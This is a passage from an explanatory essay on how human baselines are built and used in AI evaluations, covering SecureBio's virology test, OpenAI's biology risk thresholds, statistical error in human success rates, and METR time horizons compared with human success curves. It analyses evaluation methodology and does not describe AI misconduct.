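| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75% |

The average is how often an expert picked at random would correctly answer a question from their own field. The percentile is the share of experts who would do worse than the model. Neither number determines the other. If ten experts all score 22%, a model that scores 23% beats all of them. If nine score 13% and the tenth scores 100%, the average is still about 22%, but the same model scores far below the tenth expert. The average matters to someone choosing between a model and whichever virologist is available, while someone who can choose the best virologist in the country would want to know about the top of the range. Some proposed scales for artificial general intelligence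 consist of a series of such percentiles.

Each expert answered a set of questions matched to the specialties they had named, while o3's 43.8% covers the entire test. SecureBio's percentiles also correct for this difference by comparing the model with each expert on only the questions that expert answered.

The correction can change whether a model passes. OpenAI uses the same test to judge whether its own models match an expert at the 80th percentile, meaning one who does better than 80% of the others. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card (the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model) for an August 2026 release, reports that 36 experts took the test and that the one at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, which OpenAI rounds to 31% and uses as its threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 33.6%, would pass. But it outperformed only 75% of the experts when SecureBio compared it with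 them on their own questions. With 36 experts, the gap between 75% and 80% is two people, so this may be chance, but a threshold on the raw scores is still a different test from a matched comparison.

### Why the virologists scored so low

Professionals averaged 22.1% in their own specialty, which seems very poor but is largely due to the scoring. Each question has four to ten statements, and a person gets credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones. If errors are independent, an expert who judges each statement correctly three times in four would get a five-statement question right only 24% of the time.

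Another version of the test, in which people and models had to pick a single answer, shows how much this matters. OpenAI's (2025) system card for o3, published that April, reports an average human score of 40%. All of OpenAI's models beat that score, including the older GPT-4o.

Question selection also lowered the scores, because SecureBio removed questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. METR's filter for its shortest software tasks raised scores instead.

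SecureBio describes each answer in the key as the consensus of a few virologists, so an expert who would handle a problem differently loses the point. It concludes that individual experts were worse than expected at identifying the consensus and that leading models were surprisingly good at it, probably because their training data contain the views of so many specialists. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the models' lead partly reflects their ability to predict what a group of experts would agree on. SecureBio also found a few cases where AI systems consistently disagreed with the key, and it is no longer sure that expert opinion is a reliable standard for judging them.

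The 22.1% is useful for comparing people and models under the same unusual rules. For these reasons, though, it doesn't mean that virologists fail at nearly four fifths of the problems in their laboratories. At work they can ask several colleagues, try one remedy after another, and make progress with a partly right answer.

By that comparison, the first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024. SecureBio didn't have the human results needed to show this until more than a year later. In August 2026, both of the GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI tested scored above its 31% threshold.

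Newer scores are hard to compare with the original ones, however, because developers use different versions of the test. SecureBio's had 322 questions, and OpenAI's has 350. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) starts from a 279-question version, leaves out the 172 questions that require images, and states that its results apply only to the remaining 107 text questions. The experts' 22.1% came from tests that included images, so it isn't a proper human baseline for the text-only set.

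### OpenAI's median expert and expert consensus

OpenAI has its own test of practical laboratory knowledge, which it calls "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting". It built the test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and has never published the questions. There are 60 of them, each with four possible answers. OpenAI has compared its models with three human results on this test:

| Human standard | Score |
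|---|---|
| Median expert | 57% |
| Expert at the 80th percentile | 63% |
| Expert consensus | 80% |

The consensus score is well above even the 80th-percentile expert's. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI explains it as "treating the most common expert response to each question as correct". The wording is loose, but OpenAI most likely took the panel's most common answer to each question and marked it against the key. On that reading, the panel got 48 of the 60 questions right.

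A panel can do much better than its members because their mistakes are often scattered. Suppose four of ten experts choose the right answer to a question, and two choose each of the three wrong ones. The most common answer is correct, even though most of the experts are wrong. If this happened on every question, the consensus would score 100% and the average expert would score 40%. OpenAI's panel scored less than 100%, presumably because on a fifth of the questions more experts chose the same wrong answer than chose the right one.

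The consensus is therefore closer to a team's result than an individual's, although the experts didn't have to confer. Like ARC Prize's 100%, it combines several people's successes, but it usually requires a much larger share of them to succeed. An ARC-AGI-3 environment counts as "solvable by humans" even if only two of ten players solve it, while two of ten experts with the right answer would usually be outvoted.

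The date at which OpenAI's models pass the human standard shifts by well over a year depending on which standard OpenAI emphasises. In December 2024, OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reported that all the models OpenAI tested beat the median expert but none beat the experts' consensus. By the following August, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), all the tested models beat the 80th-percentile expert but still scored below the consensus. GPT-5.5 Pro was the first model in these cards to beat the consensus. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that it scored 81.67%, equivalent to 49 questions out of 60, one more than the consensus.

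Both GPT-5.6 models passed in August, the better one with 82.97%, but only after OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI did this to avoid underestimating the models, which sometimes decline to answer biology questions for safety reasons. This seems sensible for finding out what a model could do in the wrong hands, but it raises the model's score too much, because the model would surely have got some of those questions wrong.

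OpenAI has not always been consistent about what its human figures represent. On another test, which asks scientists to find the error in a laboratory protocol, 19 researchers with doctorates provided the baseline. The December 2024 card gives their consensus score as 57%, while the o3 and GPT-5.5 cards give it as 54%. The GPT-5.6 card describes 54% as the score of the 80th-percentile expert. The later label is more plausible, since people write their own answers on this test and there may be no "most common" one. Similarly, the GPT-5.5 card calls the virologists' 22.1% a median, whereas the GPT-5.6 card calls it a mean.

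Even "percentile" can mean more than one thing. In the December 2024 card, OpenAI placed its models at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of humans for persuasive writing. It meant that a randomly picked model argument had an 80% to 90% chance of being rated better than a randomly picked human argument. This compares pieces of writing and doesn't measure what share of people the models can out-argue, because one person may write both strong and weak arguments.

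### How far the human standard decides a risk classification

OpenAI runs these biology tests to decide how dangerous a model might be. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a model has "High" capability in biology and requires extra safeguards if it could meaningfully help novices create a known severe threat. OpenAI assumes that a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, so it checks whether models match experts on four tests of that skill.

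| Test | Threshold | Human standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 80th-percentile expert | Above |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 80th-percentile expert | Below, at 44.14% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | Expert consensus | Above, with refusals counted as correct |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 80th-percentile expert | Above |

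The model passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI gave this as its reason for continuing to treat it as High. The median expert score on the published protocols was 42%. If that had been the standard, the model would have passed all four tests and its classification would have been the same.

The choice of standard might have mattered more for o3. In April 2025, OpenAI had human results for three of these tests, and versions of o3 beat the typical expert on all three. They also beat the 80th-percentile expert on the tacit-knowledge test. But no version reached the consensus score on that test or the 54% on published protocols, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such results, concluded that o3 was not High, though the company wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices. A rule based on the median expert would have pointed to the higher classification.

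A good argument for such a rule is that a novice has no expert to consult, so a model that advises as well as an ordinary virologist, at any hour and for almost nothing, could already be a great help. Waiting until the model matches the top fifth of experts would delay the safeguards. The argument for a higher standard is that written questions cover only part of laboratory work. SecureBio stresses that its test doesn't measure how hazardous a model is, and a model may need to score far above ordinary experts on the test before its advice makes much difference to what a beginner can do in the laboratory. If so, the higher threshold roughly allows for what the test leaves out, though OpenAI hasn't shown that the 80th percentile is the right place to set it.

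OpenAI calls its thresholds "indicative", so the comparisons with experts don't settle a model's classification by themselves. GPT-5.5 fell short of the experts on published protocols and, leaving refusals aside, on tacit knowledge, but OpenAI continued to treat it as High because it had treated earlier models that way. Missing a threshold evidently isn't enough to remove the classification from a model family that already has it.

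OpenAI also has a "Critical" level, for models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, but it doesn't use human success rates to set the thresholds for this level. On one protein-design test the threshold is 30%, and on a DNA-design test a model must beat a freely available computer program 90% of the time. OpenAI based these fixed thresholds on a survey of 20 independent experts and advice from its own specialists about which success rate would be dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol scored below both.

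## How much error a human success rate carries

When two of three professionals succeed at a task, their observed success rate is 67%, but the true rate among such professionals could be much lower or higher. The exact 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time, runs from about 9% to 99%.

For two successes in three attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 9.4% to 99.2%. At a true rate of 9.4%, two or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and at 99.2%, one or more failures would be equally rare. The interval narrows slowly as the number of attempts grows.

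| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 9% to 99% |
| 20 of 30 | 67% | 47% to 83% |
| 200 of 300 | 67% | 61% to 72% |

With only three baseliners, an evaluator will often reach the wrong verdict. Suppose professionals really succeed in 50% of attempts and an AI system in 60%, so the system should pass a human-relative rule. Half the time, at least two of the three baseliners will succeed, which makes the observed human rate 67% or 100%, and the system fails.

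Percentiles are uncertain too. OpenAI took its virology threshold from the 80th-percentile expert in a group of 36. If those experts were a random sample of virologists, the true 80th-percentile score could lie between the group's 24th and 34th scores, counting from the lowest.

### How many attempts a comparison needs

To tell two success rates apart, an evaluator needs far more attempts than most human baselines contain. *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives a standard approximation for the number of attempts on each side:

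*n* = (1.96√[2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)] + 0.84√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)])² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 60% and 70%, *n* is about 356. It falls to about 80 for rates of 60% and 80%, and rises to nearly 1,500 for rates of 60% and 65%.

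AI attempts are usually much cheaper than human ones, but running more of them helps only up to a point, because the error in the human rate remains. Even if the evaluator knew the system's rate exactly, distinguishing 60% from 70% would take about 170 to 180 independent human attempts. METR's main collection of software tasks drew on 140 people in total.

An evaluator can sometimes use fewer attempts by comparing people and the AI system task by task. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which describes a software library for such tests, explains that paired comparisons between models have more statistical power when both models find the same questions hard. The reduction is probably smaller when comparing people with models, because they often struggle with different tasks.

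### Repeated attempts and pooled tasks

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Four attempts by one programmer aren't independent, because they all depend on that person's skill. The last three therefore add less information than attempts by three new people would.

Medical researchers handle the same problem by multiplying their sample size by a "design effect". It equals 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of measurements per person and ρ is the correlation between them. *The Kids FACE FEARS Pragmatic Randomized Trial*, on therapy for anxious children, assumes four measurements per child and a correlation of 0.5, which gives a design effect of 2.5.

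METR's contractors also made about four attempts each. If their results had the same correlation, which is only a guess, their 563 attempts would give about as much information as 225 independent ones. If each person always succeeded or always failed, the attempts would give only as much information as 140 independent ones, one for each person.

On many of METR's tasks, GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed, so further attempts at those tasks would add almost no information. Chandrahas recommends resampling whole clusters, such as all the answers to one question, when calculating a confidence interval. For a human baseline, that means resampling people and tasks as well as individual attempts.

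Pooling attempts across tasks gives a much narrower interval than METR could calculate for any single task. For the 62% human success rate on METR's main collection, treating the roughly 460 attempts as independent gives an interval of about 58% to 67%, and a design effect of 2.5 widens it to about 55% to 69%.

A pooled success rate depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose people succeed at 80% of short tasks and 30% of long ones, while an AI system succeeds at 70% and 20%. If the people make 20 attempts at short tasks and 80 at long ones, their pooled rate is 40%. If the system divides its attempts equally, its pooled rate is 45%. The system appears better than the people, although it is ten percentage points worse at both kinds of task. Giving each task the same weight for people and the system would remove this error. Even then, a pooled rate of 50% could come from tasks that everyone solves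 half the time or from a mixture of trivial and impossible tasks.

### What reviews of human baselines found

Many well-known comparisons with people rest on less evidence than METR's. The "human performance" figure for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, came from a single graduate student, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) found gaps in the human results behind claims that models had beaten people on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests. Some of those results left out the number of participants, how researchers had recruited them, or how much their scores varied.

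*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found no real evidence that language models had become superhuman. It also noted that existing tests couldn't show that people were still better.

In *Position*, the broadest review of human baselines, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on research about measurement and AI evaluation to recommend how to design, carry out and report such baselines. They turned their recommendations into a checklist and applied it to 115 baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI systems. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably.

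*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, relies on that review for several of its requirements. It cites the review for the advice to choose the number of participants with a calculation like the one above, and for the warning that evaluators sometimes shorten the human version of a test to save money. It also cites the review on claims that a model scores "above human average" when it is unclear which humans are meant.

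### Conditions that must match

If people and AI systems face different tests, adding participants only narrows the interval around the wrong number. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) shows how many conditions an evaluator has to consider. In this benchmark, AI systems had to build AI agents for seven business jobs, such as checking invoices or answering bank customers. Two people who hadn't helped write the task also attempted each job.

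Unclear instructions lower the human success rate, since a person who misreads a task may fail at something they could have done. Developers often refine a model's prompt over many trial runs, while a person taking the same test usually reads the instructions once. In AppSci-Bench, though, discovering the requirements was part of the skill being tested. People and models had to question a simulated customer who gave details only when asked, and people uncovered 83% of the requirements while the best model uncovered 65%.

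The human and AI tasks also have to match. *CogArena* (2026), which gives AI agents psychology experiments, takes its human results from earlier studies. Its images for one visual test are probably easier than the original photographs, so people would likely score higher on the new version, making the borrowed human rate too low.

A tighter time limit also lowers the human rate, and fatigue can do the same in long sessions. AppSci-Bench gave people a soft limit of four hours and its standard agent at most three. The extra hour favours the people, although a model and a person do different amounts of work in three hours. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, gave experts the same time and computing budgets as the AI systems. But the experts were first paid to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours, which probably raised their scores. That preparation seems fair,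 since a model has already been trained on much of the literature.

Better tools usually raise the human rate, and AI assistance can change what the rate measures. AppSci-Bench's participants could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, with Claude Opus 4.8. Srivastava and colleagues compared them with an agent that ran on the same model. This comparison gives a useful estimate of what a person adds to Opus 4.8, but it doesn't measure how often professionals succeed without AI. *TasteVal* handles this more carefully. Its experts and AI systems use the same AI model to write code, but the experts have to design the experiments and interpret the results themselves.

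Extra attempts raise the human rate if the evaluator keeps only the best. *TasteVal* uses the best of at least two expert attempts on each task. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of two would succeed 75% of the time. Comparing one attempt per person with the model's best of several makes people look worse. In AppSci-Bench, the human scores include every attempt, while the agent's score is the average of three successful builds. Leaving out failed builds favours the agent.

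Weak motivation lowers the human rate, as METR suspects happened when its pay scheme rewarded contractors for giving up early. Cowley and colleagues recommend including easy questions to catch people who aren't paying attention, which removes careless failures. They also suggest dropping trials that are too difficult or frustrating, in case participants lose interest. But this also removes genuine failures, so it can push the rate above what people would achieve on the full test.

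A lenient grader raises the human success rate, and an answer key that most people disagree with lowers it. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks of social and common-sense reasoning. On average, people's answers matched the key 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they matched it 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A model that scored 90% on that test would be better than people at predicting the key, but probably not at recognising support. Part of the disagreement may also come from the format, because participants moved sliders instead of choosing an answer.

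Some test conditions can differ without making a comparison unfair. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, advises evaluators always to use the same scoring criteria and graders. It allows prompts to differ between models when the aim is to find the best each can do. By the same logic, people can have a comfortable interface and short breaks, provided the report mentions them.

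### What two people per task can show

AppSci-Bench reports both human scores for every job, so readers can see how much they differ. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Job | Two human scores | Agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Recording customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Reviewing compliance | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 |
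| Airline customer service | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions about sales data | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer service | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 |

Across the seven jobs, people averaged 0.58 and the agent 0.54. The agent beat the human average on three jobs, but it beat the better of the two people only on slides. If the lower human score were the standard, the agent would be ahead on four jobs and tied on a fifth.

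Two people are too few to settle any of these comparisons. The standard error of an average of two scores is half the difference between them, and a conventional 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors on each side of that average. For customer calls, this interval covers the whole scale from 0 to 1. For invoices, both people scored 0.99, so the interval has zero width, which is no more believable. Srivastava and colleagues sensibly treat each human attempt as a point of comparison and conclude that neither people nor AI systems are consistently ahead.

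### How errors in human data affect AI results

Even a fixed threshold can depend on human data, as METR's time horizon does for its task lengths. METR models an AI system's chance of success at a task as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the task's length for people, *h* is the system's 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model treats *t* as exact, although a single human time is usually only within a factor of three of the true length. Averaging three of them, if their errors are independent, narrows this to a factor of about 1.8.

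Random errors in estimated task lengths bias time horizons rather than cancelling out, as METR explains in its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions. METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks it rates longest, because an overestimate helps put a task in that group. A system that solves them gets credit for longer work than it has done, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest systems. The 80% horizon tends to be too short, because when METR rates a long task as a short one, a system's failures on it appear in a range where the system should almost always succeed.

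To estimate the size of the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths and used the resulting changes in the horizons to extrapolate back to data with no noise. This extrapolation lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised its 80% horizon by 9%. The method is rough, since adding as much noise as the data probably already contain sometimes left the 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. A simpler check, which capped every task at eight hours, lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%.

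ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts has the opposite effect and raises horizons. METR's note lists this among the changes METR had not tried. The two errors may partly offset each other, but the estimates come from separate analyses, so one can't simply combine them.

Opus 4.6 did unusually well on METR's machine learning research problems, where human scores also set the pass mark. All of these problems are public, and when METR left out its public tasks, the model's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them and thinks the drop illustrates how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

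The choice of success curve and the choice of tasks also add uncertainty. METR found that other reasonable success curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. When it changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because its few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. The point where human and AI success curves cross is subject to all these uncertainties, plus the error in the human success rate.

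### What a usable report must contain

McCaslin and colleagues require a report to give the number of participants, their qualifications and their results. For full marks, it must also describe how the evaluators recruited the participants, give a measure of uncertainty, and disclose any important differences between the human and AI tests. In their checklist, they also ask how the evaluators elicited human performance, which would cover incentives and effort.

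That is a good start, but a reader who wants to use a human success rate as a threshold needs more detail:

- who took part, how the evaluators found them, and whether their expertise matched the particular tasks they attempted
- the number of people, tasks and attempts, with successes and failures for each task
- the instructions, time limit, tools, AI assistance and pay, along with any differences from the AI test
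- the scoring rules, who applied them, and whether the pass mark came from the same people's results
- every excluded attempt or task, with the reason, and separate counts for people who ran out of time, submitted a wrong answer or quit
- the statistic that serves as the human standard, with an interval that allows for repeated attempts by the same people

Publishing anonymized results for each attempt would be better still. Readers could then recalculate the rate under a different rule for people who quit, or check whether one very good baseliner accounts for most of the successes.

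## Where the human and AI success curves cross

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, posted on LessWrong in early 2026, compares METR's success curve for its contractors with its curves for AI systems. The point where an AI system's curve crosses the contractors' curve is that system's human-relative time horizon. The author had shared the idea with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo later wrote about a similar crossing point.

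The task length at which the human and AI success curves cross depends heavily on how often people succeed. With METR's human data, the crossing point for Claude Opus 4.5 is 444 billion minutes. If people succeeded about twice as often on 16-hour tasks, it would be 36 minutes.

### The success-curve formula

The author models the chance of success at a task that takes people *t* minutes as

*p*(*t*) = σ(*a* − *b* log₂ *t*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

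The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is 50%. The intercept *a* determines success on one-minute tasks, because log₂ 1 is zero. The slope *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, since each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^*b*. METR uses the same curve with different symbols.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 for AI systems on METR's original tasks, which means the odds of failure rise by a factor of about 1.8 each time task length doubles. For the contractors, the slope is 0.38 and the factor is about 1.5, so their success falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

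The 50% horizon is the length at which *a* − *b* log₂ *t* equals zero, which is 2^(*a*/*b*) minutes. Two curves cross where their values of *a* − *b* log₂ *t* are equal:

log₂ *t* = (*a*_AI − *a*_human) / (*b*_AI − *b*_human)

If the AI system's curve starts higher and falls more steeply, the system is more reliable than people on tasks shorter than *t* and less reliable on longer ones.

### GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5

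The contractors' 50% horizon is 98 minutes, the "1.5 hours" that METR considers too low. With a slope of 0.38, their intercept is 0.38 × log₂ 98, or 2.51. At 16 hours (960 minutes), the formula gives a success rate of σ(2.51 − 0.38 × 9.91), or 22%.

GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and a slope of 0.58, so its intercept is about 4.12. Its intercept differs from the contractors' by 1.6 and its slope by 0.20, so the two curves cross where log₂ *t* is about 8, at about 260 minutes. The author's unrounded figures give 269 minutes, or roughly 4.5 hours. At that length, GPT-5 and the contractors both succeed on only about 36% of tasks, and it is debatable whether either "can" do them.

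Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, a slope of 0.40 and an intercept of about 3.27. These values give the following success rates:

| Task length | Contractors | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 86% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 67% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 38% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 16% | 33% |

Opus 4.5 is ahead of the contractors in every row, and its curve falls almost in parallel with theirs. The intercepts differ by 0.76 and the slopes by 0.02, so the curves cross where log₂ *t* is about 38. These rounded inputs put the crossing point at about 240 billion minutes, while the unrounded ones put it at 444 billion, or more than 800,000 years. The curves predict that both Opus 4.5 and the contractors would succeed at a task of that length about five times in a million.

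The author warns against taking the 444 billion figure literally. A more modest reading is that Opus 4.5 did better on average than METR's contractors at every task length METR tested. When a commenter asked for evidence that Claude was already a "supercoder", the author replied that they weren't even claiming it is human-level at coding, since better-motivated engineers might do much better than METR's contractors.

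### Why similar slopes make the crossing point explode

Writing the crossing point in terms of the 50% horizons makes the cause easier to see. If *H*_AI and *H*_human are the two horizons, the curves cross at

*H*_AI × (*H*_AI / *H*_human)^*k*, where *k* = *b*_human / (*b*_AI − *b*_human)

GPT-5's 50% horizon is 1.4 times the contractors', and *k* is 1.9, so the curves cross at just under twice GPT-5's horizon (1.4^1.9). For Opus 4.5, the ratio is 2.9 and *k* is 19, so the curves cross at hundreds of millions of times its horizon (2.9^19).

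A small error in the slope therefore changes the result greatly. In the table below, only the slope for Opus 4.5 changes, while its 50% horizon stays at 289 minutes.

| Slope for Opus 4.5 | Crossing point |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | About 460,000 years |
| 0.41 | About 490 years |
| 0.42 | About 16 years |
| 0.45 | About 71 days |
| 0.50 | About 6 days |
| 0.58 | About 38 hours |

If the system's slope matches the human slope of 0.38, the curves are parallel and never meet. If its slope is lower, they meet at some very short length, and the system is ahead on everything longer. The author therefore treats matching the human slope, with a higher intercept, as the condition for beating people at every length.

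METR can't measure slopes to two decimal places. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 of METR's original tasks took people between one and four hours. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 is uncertain too. Even if the model's slope were exactly 0.40, the crossing point would be about 14 hours at the lower end of the horizon's confidence interval (1 hour 49 minutes) and a 24-digit number of minutes at the upper end (20 hours 25 minutes).

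Errors in task lengths matter less if they affect every task equally. If all of METR's human times were too long by the same factor, both curves would shift together, and the crossing point would change by only that factor. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found is serious for a fixed-threshold horizon but small compared with the changes in the table.

Uneven errors are more troublesome because they change the slopes. A single slope also averages the flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes with the steeper stretches around it. The contractors' results may not flatten in the same place, and the crossing point depends on a difference of a few hundredths between the two average slopes.

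### How the human success rate moves the verdict

Because METR considers its human data poor, the author also tried a stronger hypothetical baseline, in which people succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. The intercept stays at 2.51, so their success rate on one-minute tasks doesn't change. For the curve to pass through 50% at 960 minutes, the slope has to fall to 2.51 / 9.91, or about 0.25.

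Compared with these stronger people, Opus 4.5's unchanged success curve crosses the human curve at log₂ *t* = 0.76 / 0.146, or about 5.2, which is 36 minutes. At that length, both succeed at about 77% of tasks. On four-hour tasks, the people would succeed 62% of the time and Opus 4.5 would succeed 53% of the time.

Most of the change comes from the first few percentage points:

| Assumed human success at 16 hours | Crossing point for Claude Opus 4.5 |
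|---|---|
| 22% (METR's curve) | About 240 billion minutes |
| 25% | About 5 years |
| 30% | About 93 hours |
| 40% | About 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 50% | About 36 minutes |
| 80% | About 6 minutes |

Sampling error could easily span several of these rows. Suppose METR had 40 independent human attempts at 16-hour tasks and 9 succeeded, which is about 22%. The exact 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 11% to 38%. If the true rate were at the top of that range, the curves would cross at under four hours, but if it were at the bottom, people's success would fall faster than the model's and the model would be ahead at every realistic task length.

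The 50% assumption doesn't especially favor people. With the intercept still at 2.51, the eight-hour horizon that Kwa and colleagues expected implies 43% success at 16 hours and a crossing point of about 86 minutes for Opus 4.5. If METR's expectation had been right, Opus 4.5 would have passed the 50% rule on four-hour tasks but failed the human-relative one.

The 80% row is harder to believe, because it requires a human slope of only 0.11 on METR's scale. At that slope, task length would barely affect whether people succeed. METR considers a benchmark's time horizon uninformative if more than half the AI models tested on it have slopes below 0.25.

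The stronger baseline can also change which AI system looks better. With METR's human curve, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max crosses the human success rate at 440 minutes, far behind Opus 4.5. Assuming people succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max crosses at 39.4 minutes and Opus 4.5 at 35.9. The order changes because Opus 4.5 is better on long tasks but slightly worse on short ones, and the stronger baseline moves the crossing points to short tasks.

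The contractors' shallow slope may also come partly from combining many people into one curve. Suppose half of them have a 50% horizon of 16 minutes, the other half have one of 10 hours, and everyone has a steep slope of 0.8. The group would succeed at half of 98-minute tasks and 19% of 16-hour tasks, which is close to METR's human curve, yet each person's success rate would fall faster with task length than GPT-5's. The group's successes on long tasks would come almost entirely from the better half, so a system would in effect be compared with experts on long tasks and with a mixture of experts and non-experts on short ones.

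### The trend and the forecasts

From the early GPT models to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months. If both trends continued, the human-relative horizon would reach one month in December 2026, and the 50% horizon would reach one month in November 2030.

In these forecasts, the figure of 3% human success on month-long tasks fits the curve only if a month means 720 hours (30 days of 24 hours), which is more than four months of full-time work. For a task that takes one working month, about 167 hours, the human success rate on the same curve is about 7%.

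Most of the difference between the two doubling times follows from the formula. If an AI system's slope stays at 0.58 and the human slope at 0.38, the crossing point grows as the 50% horizon raised to the power 0.58 / (0.58 − 0.38), or 2.9. If the 50% horizon doubles every 6.8 months, the crossing point therefore doubles every 2.3 months. The system does overtake people on longer and longer tasks, but the faster doubling is mostly the same progress measured differently, and it would be a mistake to count it as additional evidence that AI is accelerating.

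The author thinks the human-relative trend is faster than exponential. An exponential trend never becomes infinite, so AI systems would never overtake people at every length. If AI slopes keep getting shallower until they match the human slope, the crossing point becomes infinite on a particular date. The author represents this with a hyperbola:

*H* = *A* / (*T*_c − *T*)^*m*

Here *T* is the current date, *T*_c is the date at which AI systems pass people at every length, and *A* and *m* are fitted constants. The projected date changes surprisingly little with the human baseline:

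| Assumed human success at 16 hours | Projected date for passing people at every length |
|---|---|
| 22% (METR's curve) | 2 September 2026 |
| 50% | 28 December 2026 |
| 80% | 16 April 2027 |

A stronger baseline cuts Opus 4.5's horizon from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes but delays the projected date by less than four months. That delay might not matter to a forecaster, but an evaluator deciding what a system can do today gets opposite answers from the two baselines.

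METR's 50% horizon has no equivalent date. It equals 2^(*a*/*b*), so it becomes infinite only if the slope *b* reaches zero, which would mean that longer tasks were no harder than shorter ones. *AI 2027* projected that METR's fixed-threshold horizons would become infinite in finite time. The author considers that projection poorly supported but finds it much more plausible that the crossing point would do so.

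The statistical evidence is weaker than the exact dates suggest. The author compared the two kinds of trend using Akaike weights, which are higher for trends that fit the data closely with fewer parameters. For the human-relative horizon, the hyperbola got a weight of 0.99 and the exponential 0.01, while for METR's 50% horizon they got 0.45 and 0.55. But the author left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly because METR had tested them differently, and concedes that the weights are very sensitive to which models are included. Extending the trend in the slope alone gives a date of around 2029 instead of 2026. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches a more sceptical conclusion, stated in its title.

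### Objections to the crossing point

One commenter on *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* disputed that AI slopes were getting shallower. A system's slope, *b*, equals 1.39 divided by log₂ of the ratio of its 50% horizon to its 80% horizon, so a larger ratio means a shallower slope. For OpenAI's models, the commenter listed ratios of 5.54 for GPT-4, 4.39 for o3 and 5.36 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The newest model on the list therefore had a slightly steeper slope than GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

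The author answered that a regression on OpenAI's models after GPT-3 shows a statistically significant trend (p ≈ 0.04), and that adding Opus 4.5 strengthens it. But across all companies, the trend is significant only with Opus 4.5 included. A forecast of when AI slopes will match the human slope shouldn't depend so much on one model, especially one with such a wide confidence interval. The author seems to partly agree, and prefers to extrapolate the horizons rather than the slopes.

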